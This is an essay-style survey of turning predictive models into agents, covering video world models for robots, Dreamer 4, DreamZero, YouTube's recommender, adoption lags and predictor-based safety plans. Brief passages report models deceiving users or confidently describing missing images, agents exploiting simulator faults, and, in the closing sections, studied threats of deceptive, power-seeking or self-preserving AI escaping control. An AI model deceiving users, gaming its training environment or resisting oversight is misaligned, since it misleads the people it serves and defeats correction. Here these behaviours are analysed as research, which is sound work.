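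### Testing robots in generated video

Testing a robot policy properly takes hundreds of trials on real machines, and some tests are too dangerous to run. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a way to run many of these tests in generated video. Google DeepMind trained Veo 2, its text-to-video generator, further on robot recordings until it could predict what four cameras would record after a given series of arm positions. A policy then controlled the simulated robot for eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether it had succeeded.

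The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag, and checked Veo's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. Veo ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. Its predictions are therefore good enough for choosing between policies, but not for deciding whether one is reliable enough to sell.

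The team also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, distracting toys or a coloured cloth to the scene, then built the same scenes in reality. To measure the error in the simulator's ranking, the team found, for each item, the largest real gap between it and any other item that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averaged these gaps. For example, if three policies really succeed 70%, 60% and 40% of the time and the simulator predicts 45%, 50% and 20%, it has swapped the first two. Their real success rates are 10 percentage points apart, so the error is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. When the team ranked the kinds of change by how much they harmed its best policy, the error was 0.06. Unfamiliar objects did the most harm because, as the videos showed, the robot often reached for a familiar object instead.

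Generated video also exposed dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside when told to close it. The real robot made the same mistakes when the team repeated these tests with props. But Veo sometimes made objects appear from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else, and it had especially great difficulty with small objects.

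Building such a simulator no longer requires a large company. *OSCAR* (2026) presents one that was trained on a single GPU and works with several kinds of robot, and its scores also correlate with real results. The largest practical use may be in driving. According to the encyclopedia article *Genie (world model)*, the robotaxi company Waymo adapted Genie 3 in February 2026 to simulate traffic for its cars. That was six months after Genie 3 was announced, but Waymo has the same parent company as Genie 3's developer, Google DeepMind, so outsiders might have needed longer.

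In all these tests, the video model only assesses a policy that already works without it, so the model hasn't become part of an agent. It becomes part of one when the policy learns from the experience the model generates.

### Dreamer 4

In September 2025, Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. DreamerV3 had found diamonds by trial and error in the real game. Robots can't safely learn that way, so Dreamer 4 was given only 2,541 hours of recordings of hired players, with their mouse and keyboard actions. Genie 3 could not have served as the simulated world in which Dreamer 4 practiced, because it accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button.

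*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* divides the training into three phases:

1. **Prediction.** One network compresses each frame into a set of numbers. A transformer then learns to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the player's actions.
2. **Adding an agent.** The team gives the transformer an extra input for the task, such as mining iron ore, and adds two small output networks, called *heads*. The *policy head* learns to predict what the human player did next, and the *reward head* learns to predict when the task succeeds. The transformer keeps training on video as well.
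3. **Imagination training.** The team freezes the transformer. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy head chooses actions, the transformer generates what follows, and the reward head scores it. RL changes only the policy head and a new *value head*, which estimates future reward.

Dreamer 4 keeps its predictor fixed in the third phase, so it shows that a fixed video model can train an agent to do better than expected from the people it learned to imitate. Training the whole transformer in this phase helped only slightly more.

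The team designed the model to keep the goal from influencing its video predictions. The policy and reward heads can use everything in the video, but the part of the transformer that generates video doesn't receive the task as an input. If it did, it might learn that diamonds usually turn up in recordings labelled "mine a diamond", and the agent would practise in a simulation where diamonds were too easy to find. For the same reason, in the second phase the transformer learned to predict video only from randomly chosen recordings, while the policy head learned from recordings in which players completed one of the tasks.

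The RL rule compares the reward that follows an imagined action with what the value head expected. The difference is the action's advantage, A. Training then makes the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = ½ × mean{A < 0} log π(a | s) − ½ × mean{A ≥ 0} log π(a | s) + 0.3 × KL(π, π₀)

The first term makes worse-than-expected actions less likely, and the second makes the others more likely. Only the sign of A matters. If the value head predicted 0.4 and the agent got 0.6, the action counts as much as one that got 20 more than predicted, so tasks with large rewards don't dominate training. KL measures how far the policy π has moved from π₀, a copy saved before the RL began. Like the penalty Ziegler and colleagues used on GPT-2, this term discourages behaviour unlike anything in the recordings. The predictor is also most likely to be wrong about such behaviour.

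#### Results in Minecraft

Each agent played 1,000 games of an hour each. The table gives the percentage of games in which it obtained each item.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, OpenAI's earlier agent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from the video predictor | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
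| Dreamer 4 (the previous row plus imagination training) | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

VPT had been trained to imitate 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, with actions inferred by another network. Gemma 3 is a Google model trained on text and images. Learning to predict Minecraft video prepared an agent better for playing than Gemma's much larger training did. It raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 16.9% before any RL. Practice inside the predictor then raised the rate to 29.0% and cut the average time needed from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The diamond result is weaker, since the 0.7% success rate represents seven successes in 1,000 games.

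Dreamer 4 also relied on people to plan the route to a diamond. It learned how to carry out each step, but during the tests it followed a list of 25 instructions written by the team, from collecting ten logs to mining with an iron pickaxe. It probably needed the list, because training multiplied a reward by 0.997 for each frame of delay. At 20 frames a second, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its value.

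Much of the team's work went into making the model faster. A standard diffusion model that removed noise from each frame in 64 steps generated 0.8 frames a second. Cutting this to 4 steps raised the speed to 9.1 frames a second but made the video much worse, increasing its error score from 306 to 875. Training the network to take large steps brought the score back down to 329. Having it predict the clean frame directly, and measuring its mistakes on that frame, lowered the score to 151 because small errors no longer built up as quickly. With further changes, the final model reached a score of 57 at 21 frames a second on one GPU, fast enough for a person to play in the simulation.

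People who played inside Dreamer 4's predictor completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft simulator. Oasis tended to add large structures that nobody had built when a player placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's predictor still had a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed.

The most important result for future agents may be that the predictor needed few recorded actions. With actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it achieved 85% of the benefit of having actions for every hour on one measure of accuracy, and 100% on another. It could even predict the effects of actions in parts of Minecraft that it had seen only in videos without recorded actions. If this holds for ordinary internet video, a small number of recorded actions could turn many passive video generators into simulators where agents can practise.

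### From predicted footage to movement

Video generators can also control robots directly. In February 2023, Yilun Du, Sherry Yang and colleagues introduced UniPi, which generates a video of a robot carrying out an instruction, then uses an inverse dynamics model to infer the robot's movements from the video. But generating a detailed video could take about a minute, and by then the scene might have changed.

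Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, predicts a compressed description of what comes next in a video instead of generating the images. The description leaves out details such as the exact movement of leaves. The model learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and Meta then used 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that takes actions as input. Given a picture of the desired result, a planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome resembles it. Robots controlled this way could pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in the training data, but the search took time at every step.

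Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, presented an NVIDIA system called DreamZero, which predicts video and movements together. It splits the problem like this:

P(frames, actions | past, instruction) = P(frames | past, instruction) × P(actions | past, frames).

Here "frames" means the next 1.6 seconds of video. The first factor is an ordinary video predictor, and the second is an inverse dynamics model. The second factor leaves out the instruction because the predicted frames already show what the robot should do. If they show a gripper closing around a cup, the inverse dynamics model only has to predict the motor commands that would produce that movement. DreamZero learns both factors in a single network.

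DreamZero is trained without reward. Ye and colleagues started with Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion weights, and trained it on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating a two-armed robot in homes, shops, offices and other places. As a result, the video it predicts for an instruction usually shows a robot carrying out that instruction, and the real robot copies the video. Most of DreamZero's failures happened because the predicted video was wrong and the robot copied it faithfully. To limit compounding error, the program replaces the predicted frames in the model's memory with real ones after each set of movements.

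#### Reaching seven decisions a second

At first, DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. A robot that waited for each result would have stood still most of the time. Ye and colleagues let the robot carry out one set of movements while the model computed the next, and made the computation 38 times faster:

| Change | Total speedup so far |
|---|---|
| Newer GPU | 1.1 |
| Dividing each step between two GPUs | 1.8 |
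| Reusing results when successive steps hardly differ | 5.4 |
| Faster code | 14.8 |
| Less precise numbers | 16.6 |
| Training for one denoising step instead of four | 38 |

The final version takes 0.15 seconds per decision, or about seven decisions a second. The last change was to cut the denoising steps from four to one. On a table-clearing test, this cut alone lowered the share of the work the robot completed from 83% to 52%, because its movements depended on video that was still full of noise. The team therefore trained a version called DreamZero-Flash to choose clean movements from noisy video, and it reached 74%. With only ten trials per version, we can't be sure that Flash is worse than the four-step version.

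#### New tasks and new robots

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with *vision-language-action models*, which start from a model trained on text and still images and learn to output movements. All the tests used places and objects that weren't in the 500 hours. On familiar types of task, DreamZero completed an average of 62.2% of the work, compared with 27.4% for the best vision-language-action model, even though that model had also trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. On ten new tasks, including ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%. The vision-language-action models often reached for an object and tried to pick it up regardless of the instruction.

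These figures include partial credit for unfinished tasks. On another robot, DreamZero completed an average of 49% of the work on new tasks but finished only 22.5% of them, compared with 12.5% for the better of two rivals. It had learned something general about movement but was still too unreliable to be used for chores such as ironing shirts.

DreamZero also improved after the team added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, with no separate record of their movements. Its average on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%, though both figures are uncertain enough that part of the gain could be luck. DreamZero also learned to control a different robot from 30 minutes of that robot's recordings, and could pick up objects that weren't in them.

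Ye and colleagues expect better video generators to make better robots. In their tests, a 14-billion-weight model completed 50% of the work on some easy tasks, compared with 21% for a 5-billion-weight model. Zhen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action Images*, caution that a model can generate a believable future and still fail to choose good actions in a new place, which they attribute to how most systems represent actions. Their own system draws each movement as coloured spots that mark the gripper's position and direction in two camera views. The video model can then generate actions as pictures, which a simple calculation converts back into commands. The two groups could both be right, since a better video forecast helps only if the robot can carry out the movements it shows.

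### Dating the lag

Alibaba released Wan2.1's weights on 25 February 2025 (*Wan2.1 I2V 14B 720P*, 2025) and announced them the next day (Alibaba, 2025). The announcement lists the version that DreamZero uses. DreamZero appeared in February 2026, so the lag from publication to a useful result was 12 months. Someone may have reached a first demonstration with Wan2.1 sooner.

The 12 months between Wan2.1 and DreamZero are one of the cleaner measurements of how long it takes to turn a predictor into an agent. Alibaba released Wan2.1 for making images and videos, and NVIDIA used the published weights to build DreamZero. The 12 months include the time NVIDIA took to decide to build the agent and to collect 500 hours of robot data. UniPi had already shown in 2023 that the approach could work, so the wait was more for a better generator and faster computation than for the idea. NVIDIA has published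 DreamZero's weights and code, so anyone who uses them starts with a working agent.

Others followed quickly. In April 2026, Zhen and colleagues published a system built on Wan 2.2, which Alibaba had released nine months earlier, in July 2025. By June, *AHA-WAM* (2026), which presents another world action model, could cite Motus, Cosmos Policy and GigaWorld-Policy as well as DreamZero. *RynnValue* (2026) describes adding a separate network to NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Edge, which also generates video and actions together. The network estimates progress towards the goal and guides the model while the robot is working, which adds an explicit measure of success to a system that otherwise imitates.

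### How far these systems have got

Generated worlds still change when they shouldn't. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a visitor who turns a corner in a castle and comes back to find an extra tower. Google DeepMind acknowledges that details drift as a Genie 4 simulation gets longer, and that scenes with several independent agents remain difficult. An agent could learn to exploit such faults, as Ha and Schmidhuber's did in Doom. Drift also makes it hard to train agents for long tasks. If a robot puts a key in a drawer and the simulator doesn't keep it there, the robot can't learn to go back for it.

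Robots that act on predicted video have short memories too. DreamZero's memory covers 6.6 seconds, so it needs help with any job that depends on what happened a minute ago. Ye and colleagues also expect it to struggle with precise work such as inserting a key. DreamZero runs on two NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, while some vision-language-action models make more than 20 decisions a second on a consumer graphics card.

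In November 2026, *W2A* still described most world action models as too slow for real-time control. It uses the video model only during training, when a smaller action model learns from the video model's internal calculations. The robot then runs without generating video, which saves time but removes the predicted footage that would let engineers see what the robot was trying to do when something went wrong.

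The date of general deployment is harder to establish than that of any other end point. Waymo has a simulator and runs cars on public roads, but the cars don't use the simulator to steer. Genie 3 has been open to some paying subscribers in the United States since January 2026. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Genie 4 launched only for selected testers. The published results for the robot controllers come from research machines, and the controllers' speed and success rates make wide commercial use by late 2026 unlikely. But a company could have put one into a product without publishing how it works.

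## The lags compared

The table lists thirteen predictors from the early, world-model, language and video cases, plus YouTube's recommender. The lag in months from publication is in brackets, and "by" marks the latest possible date. The table leaves out Solomonoff's method, which no computer can run, and systems such as MuZero, whose predictor and agent appeared together.

| Predictor | Published | First demonstration | Useful result | General deployment |
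|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context tree weighting | May 1995 | Sep 2009 (172) | Sep 2009 (172) | none |
| Go move networks | Dec 2014 | Dec 2014 (0) | Oct 2015 (10) | none |
| Atari frame predictor | Jul 2015 | Jul 2015 (0) | Mar 2019 (44) | none |
| Robot video predictor | May 2016 | Oct 2016 (5) | Oct 2016 (5) | none |
| YouTube's next-video predictor | Sep 2016 | by Dec 2018 (27) | by Dec 2018 (27) | by Dec 2018 (27) |
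| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | Sep 2019 (7) | Apr 2021 (26) | none |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Jun 2020 (about 1) | Dec 2021 (19) | May 2025 (60) |
| Image diffusion models | Jun 2020 | May 2022 (23) | May 2022 (23) | none |
| PaLM | Apr 2022 | by Oct 2022 (6) | Oct 2022 (6) | none |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Mar 2023 (16 days) | May 2024 (14) | May 2025 (26) |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Dec 2024 | Jan 2025 (25 days) | Aug 2025 (8) | unclear |
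| Wan2.1 | Feb 2025 | by Feb 2026 (12) | Feb 2026 (12) | none |
| Genie 3 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 (3) | none yet | none |

Several entries are judgement calls. The robot's useful result was only that it beat simple rules. The useful result for GPT-4 is SWE-agent, which ran on the later GPT-4 Turbo. The deployment date for GPT-3 and GPT-4 is the general release of Claude Code, which ran on neither model. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, put the start of marketing and deployment for language-model agents in late 2024. Using that date would shorten both lags by about half a year.

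For recent language models, the first demonstration came within about a month. Useful results took much longer, with a median lag of 16.5 months and eight of the twelve lags at a year or more. Only three predictors clearly led to an agent in wide use, and each took at least two years.

Some earlier predictors were also quickly demonstrated as agents. The Go and Atari networks were already choosing moves in the papers that introduced them, because the same people built both the predictor and the agent. With GPT-3 and GPT-4, people who had not built the model became able to turn it into an agent in days, without training anything. Video generators have taken longer, with lags of three months for Genie 3 and up to twelve for Wan2.1.

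### YouTube's change from prediction to reward

YouTube is the only case in the table where a company replaced a predictor that was already serving a very large audience. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a two-stage system. The first network learned to predict which video a user would watch next, given everything they had watched so far, and passed the most likely candidates to a second network, which ranked them.

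By December 2018, YouTube was also training a candidate network with reinforcement learning. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) treat each recommendation as an action. A video earns no reward unless the user clicks it, and the reward then depends on what they do with it. The network learns to maximise the total reward over the next 4 to 10 hours, so recommending a video that leads the user to others can increase that total.

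The new policy was hard to train because it had to learn from recommendations made by older ones. Suppose the old policy recommended video A 90% of the time and video B 10%, and B earns five times the reward. Naive training gives each video a probability proportional to its reward times how often the old policy recommended it. That is 0.9 × 1 for A and 0.1 × 5 for B, so the new policy still recommends A 64% of the time. The team corrected for this by weighting each example by π/β, the new policy's probability of making the recommendation divided by the old policy's, so that training converges on B.

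In live tests, this correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the old system's favourites, but had no clear effect on viewing time. A further change, which accounted for users seeing several videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. These tests compared versions of the RL system with each other, so they don't measure how much RL gained over prediction. The main evidence for that gain is the lead researcher's 2019 remark about the launch. The network was also only one of many sources of candidates, and a separate model still ranked them.

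The ranking stage has since followed. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model that estimates the long-term value of each choice, and language-model agents that rewrite it. One agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training runs and score the results. It can edit the reward itself, for instance after finding in the logs that people watch shared videos for longer. A second agent chooses once a day which versions to test on real users. YouTube has launched several of the resulting changes.

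### Other start dates and a small sample

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Measured from the end of training, Auto-GPT's lag was seven months rather than 16 days. Outsiders couldn't start for most of that time because they didn't have access to the model, but they moved quickly once they got it.

PaLM's six-month lag also depends on the starting point, because ReAct, the prompting method used with it, worked with GPT-3 too. Measured from GPT-3's publication in May 2020, the lag is 29 months, and the median for useful results rises from 16.5 to 21 months. The finding that useful results often take a year or more holds after both changes. "Days or weeks" describes how fast people react to a release more than how long they take to come up with an idea.

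Twelve cases are so few that, even if they were random draws from all the predictors that people turn into agents, the true share with a lag of a year or more could be anywhere from 35% to 90%. They are instead the cases that became well known, and several share authors or employers.

It is also hard to tell whether useful results are arriving sooner. The median lag is 26.5 months for predictors published before 2020 and 13 months for later ones. But Wan2.1 is only 21 months old, so it couldn't have had a lag as long as the Atari predictor's. A fairer comparison counts how many predictors led to a useful result within 21 months, leaving out Genie 3, which is too recent. Two of the six older predictors did, and five of the six newer ones did. Shuffling the cases at random would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer ones about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that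 the lag has shortened.

### Predictors that stayed advisers

To correct for selection, the comparison also has to include predictors that still inform people's decisions and have not been turned into agents. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in July 2021, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. More than five years later, people still use it mostly by looking at the predicted shapes.

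AlphaFold has nevertheless become part of automated design. BindCraft, a program from 2024, searches for proteins that will bind to a chosen target. It starts with a random sequence, uses AlphaFold to predict how the protein would fit the target, works out which changes would improve the prediction, and repeats. Depending on the target, 10% to 100% of the designs its makers tested bound to it. BindCraft searches over predictions, but its output is a list of sequences, and people decide which ones to make. Also in 2024, Kyle Swanson and colleagues had a team of language-model agents plan the design of nanobodies, small proteins that can block a virus. The agents chose AlphaFold as one of their tools, and humans did the laboratory work.

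Machine-learned weather forecasts have stayed further from use in agents. Google DeepMind's GraphCast appeared in December 2022, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own learned model, AIFS, into regular service in February 2025. Forecasters and the public read the results. An agent can't control the weather, so it can only use such a model to make other decisions, such as when to sell wind power. How to build an agent that uses forecasts this way is well understood. In 2020, researchers at Google and Loon flew balloons over the Pacific using a controller trained by RL, which chose each balloon's altitude partly from conventional wind forecasts. Energy traders may already do something similar with learned forecasts, but they have little reason to publish it.

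We can make a rough correction by adding AlphaFold and GraphCast to the table as predictors with no agent yet. With Genie 3, that makes fifteen cases, and the median lag to a useful result rises from 16.5 months to between 19 and 23, depending on when Genie 3 leads to one. Counting Swanson and colleagues' agents as a useful result for AlphaFold, at 40 months, doesn't change the median. But two additions are far too few, because banks, insurers and hospitals use large numbers of predictors that nobody has tried to turn into agents. If we added a dozen of those instead, fewer than half of the predictors in the table would have led to a useful agent, and there would be no median to report. The lags therefore apply only to cases where somebody wanted an agent.

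### What makes a lag short

**Actions as text.** Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much the model controls and illustrate each level with a line of code. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output. At successively higher levels, the output determines which branch of the program runs, which tool it uses, and whether it continues. At the highest level, the program runs whatever code the model writes. Moving up a level takes only a few lines of code if the model's output is already a usable command. DreamZero's builders needed 500 hours of robot recordings to get usable commands from a video model. But having usable commands explains only why demonstrations came quickly, since Auto-GPT had them and mostly failed.

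**Access.** Whether a model has open weights or an API determines who can build the agent more than how long it takes. PaLM was closed, but it had the shortest lag to a useful result of any language model in the table, because Google's own researchers did the work. The lag for Wan2.1, which was open, was twice as long.

**Readily available rewards** matter more for useful results. A program can test a code change in minutes, and YouTube collects clicks automatically as people use the site. But Wang and colleagues point out that the user satisfaction YouTube actually wants to increase shows up only after days or weeks, and the signal is noisy. Agents remain weak at tasks where attempts are hard to score. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading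 agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Readily available rewards aren't enough by themselves, though. Atari games provide a score automatically, and that lag was still 44 months.

Slow predictions held back robots but hardly affected text agents. DreamZero's builders had to make it much faster before it could control a robot smoothly, whereas a programmer can leave a coding agent running and do other work.

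**Tolerance for error.** A bad video suggestion wastes a moment, and a programmer can undo a bad code change, but a driving error can do more serious harm. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the slow-adoption argument, attributes much of the delay in self-driving to the need for field trials, which supply the data for each new generation of software. It gives the example of idle Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot and honked at each other through the night. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people grows as they hand over more control, and that developers should stop short of full autonomy.

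Thirteen cases are too few to separate the effects of five causes that tend to occur together. Still, the agents that reached wide use, for video recommendations and for programming, had rewards that were easy to obtain and mistakes that did little harm. The agents that played Go and Atari games did too, but few people needed such a product, so demand is probably another cause.

### Scoring the early forecasts

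The 2023 post *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* asked readers to score Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Gwern. One reader credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. More evidence is now available, and the table uses it to apply the tests set out earlier for each forecast.

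| Forecast | Score so far | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: general AI will be a tool by default | Right at first, then wrong | Until about late 2024, most people used language models by reading their answers. |
| Karnofsky: developers will let it act only when very confident of safety | Wrong | OpenAI released GPT-5 as an agent while reporting that it still sometimes deceived users. |
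| Karnofsky: trial and error will not produce general AI | Mostly wrong | RL contributes much of the ability of current models, though it needed a good predictor to start from. |
| Tallinn: a short program will turn a predictor into an agent | Half right | Auto-GPT ran after 16 days, but useful agents needed further training. |
| Tallinn: competition will cut the time spent waiting for humans | Mostly right | Users can switch off approval in the main coding agents. |
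| Yudkowsky: advisers will be almost as hard to make safe as agents | Undecided | Chat models usually interpret requests sensibly, but o3 confidently described missing images. |
| Armstrong: capable tools will propose that they be allowed to act | Untested | Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. |
| Gwern: users will prefer agents | Right for programming and video recommendations | Elsewhere, many people still use chatbots and forecasts as advisers. |
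| Gwern: the best predictors will choose their own data and computation | Half right | Models decide how long to think, but base models still learn mostly from data chosen for them. |
| Drexler: many limited services will replace the single general agent | Mostly wrong | One general model now does a wide range of work. |
| Drexler: people will keep strategic decisions | Right so far | YouTube's agents rewrite the reward, but people choose the final measures of success and the limits. |

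The entry for Yudkowsky is the most debatable. Several readers of the 2023 post argued that a robot running on a language model would fill a cauldron when told to, without causing the flood feared in older thought experiments. Others replied that such a model also learned about deception from its training text, and that it may be doing more than it displays. The argument concerns systems much more capable than those of 2023, so well-behaved chatbots don't settle it.

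Only Tallinn gave a probability. He put the chance that the first AGI would be harmless and tool-like at less than 10%, and he attributed a 99% estimate to Karnofsky. If it turns out otherwise, Tallinn's squared error will be less than 0.01 and the squared error for the 99% estimate will be about 0.98. But people still disagree about what would count as AGI, which could make the estimates hard to score.

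### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that a working agent is only an early step. They describe three stages, each with its own speed limit. Invention produces new methods such as language models, innovation turns the methods into products, and adoption is when people and organisations take up the products. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if invention stays fast.

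Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. In 2024, about 12% of American doctors reported using a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan notes that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week.

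According to the magazine Prospect, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor found that tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, often failed in real use. A hospital has no reason to let a system act on predictions that are too unreliable to guide its staff.

The figure for reasoning models also supports the opposite conclusion. It rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the kind of model automatically, as the follow-up acknowledges, because users no longer had to change their habits. Agents might spread in the same way if companies build them into software that people already use, as YouTube did with its RL recommender, which users didn't have to decide to adopt.

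By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, now writing with Rishi Bommasani, were putting more weight on what AI can do. They call it transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects. If AI finds new drugs faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years, so they want to know whether trials could safely be sped up. The 2025 follow-up had conceded that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself.

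The lags fit the distinction between stages, since most of the agents in the table never reached wide use. They can't confirm the forecast that adoption will take decades, because the oldest widely used language-model agents have been on sale for only about two years. Slow average adoption is also weak evidence of how quickly the fastest users act. One person with an API key was able to build Auto-GPT, while an economy changes when millions of organisations reorganise their work.

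## Safety plans built on predictors, 2022 to 2026

While companies were training language models to act, some AI safety researchers were looking for ways to get useful work from models that only predict. Their plans resemble the proposals for tools and oracles from the 2010s, except that capable predictors now existed. The researchers disagree about whether predicting what people would write is safe, since people write in pursuit of their own goals.

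### Base models as simulators

*Simulators*, an essay published in September 2022 under the pseudonym Janus, described a base model as a simulator that can produce many different characters. The goals belong to the characters rather than the model, just as the laws of physics apply equally to a rock and to a general planning a battle but have no plan themselves. A base model that continues a story about a burglar and a detective will produce both characters' schemes, but if it continues a rainfall table it will produce none.

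The blog Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with three older ideas about advanced AI, using global warming as an example. An agent would try to stop it, a genie would write one angry letter to the coal industry if told to, and an oracle would suggest a plan if asked. Janus argued that language models are none of these, although the right prompt can make them behave as if they had goals. In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves also use this view to discuss agency in language models.

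If Janus is right, the danger depends largely on which characters a prompt leads the model to simulate. A model that simulates a skilled hacker well enough will write working attack code, although the attack serves no goal of the model's own. The model's abilities are also not limited to human level, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023. A person can multiply two large primes and write the product followed by the primes, but a model that sees only the product has to factor it to predict what comes next.

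Janus limited the claim to models whose training worked as intended. A network might also predict text well for other reasons. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list nine things a language model could be, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent trying to gain power. They then ask what people could safely do with a model that is a predictor of the world.

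### Asking a predictor for useful work

Hubinger and colleagues compare training data to camera footage. For a language model, the "camera" is the process that turns events into text on the internet and then into training data. To predict the footage well, a model needs some representation of the world in front of the camera.

The obvious way to use a predictor, searching for the action with the best predicted footage, can go badly wrong. Suppose someone wants to protect a diamond and searches for the action that makes a security camera most likely to keep showing it. A thief who takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens would produce the same footage. Extracting a model's information about the diamond itself is an unsolved problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Hubinger and colleagues wanted a use for predictors that doesn't require solving it.

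Their answer is *conditioning*, in which the user supplies an observation and the model predicts what else the camera would record in a world where that observation occurred. For example, a user could supply the announcement of a research project and ask for the report published a year later. To predict the report, the model has to work out what the researchers would have found.

The user can specify observations but not the facts behind them, so the model may infer an unexpected cause. In the paper's example, a model with little information about Hubinger is told that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area and infers that he went home to his family. A model with data showing that he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer that he left because of an earthquake.

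The most serious case is when the likeliest explanation for a text is that another AI wrote it. Suppose a user asks for an outstanding paper from a future year in which AI systems write 10% of all papers, and suppose an AI's paper is 20 times as likely as a human's to be that good. The chance that an AI wrote the requested paper is then

(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 69%.

The model would mostly be predicting what an AI would write. If that AI would deceive its readers, an accurate prediction would include the deception, and the user may not realise that the predicted author is an AI. Asking for a more impressive paper makes an AI author more likely, because a human is less likely to have written it.

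Hubinger and colleagues' main remedy is to choose conditions that point to human authors. A user might date a paper to a year before AI could write research, but dates and web addresses are only observations. If a paper dated 2015 is far ahead of its time, the most likely explanation may be that someone faked the date. The user also has to know whose reasoning the model is predicting at every step of a chain of thought.

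Despite these problems, they considered conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. Prediction is a simple objective, so they thought training was more likely to produce a system that pursues it than one with a complicated goal. They also assumed that the model maximizes the accuracy of each prediction separately, without choosing early answers that make later ones easier to predict.

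Hubinger and colleagues also wanted a use that was both competitive and safe, which is hard for a plan that rules out direct planning and aims only slightly beyond human ability. Reward training could make up some of the lost competitiveness if it counts as conditioning. Ideally, a method like Ziegler and colleagues' produces a reweighted version of the original predictor, just as updating on new evidence does. But Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether models trained on human feedback were still predictors in practice.

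Later results made competitiveness a more pressing question. A developer who avoided reward training would need another way to match the gains it produced in DeepSeek's models.

### Scientist AI

Hubinger and colleagues consider human authors the safe thing to predict. Bengio and colleagues, who proposed Scientist AI in February 2025, consider imitating humans dangerous in itself, because a model may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. They want a predictor that explains why people write what they do, instead of continuing their text. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio co-leads, is developing the design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) compares the system to a scientist who tries to understand the world, unlike an agent, which tries to change it.

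The proposal rests on three "pillars of agency":

- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- **Affordances** are the actions available to a system.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for one outcome over another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess program has one because it favours winning over losing. A network that learns to give accurate probabilities for "cat" and "dog" doesn't, but it would if its designers gave cats double weight.

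Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways to act on the world) to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most such disasters. Their design tries to eliminate goal-directedness and restricts affordances to reporting probabilities. A base language model also has no goals by their definition, but the text it produces expresses many goals, and a scaffold can act on them.

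#### Theories and answers

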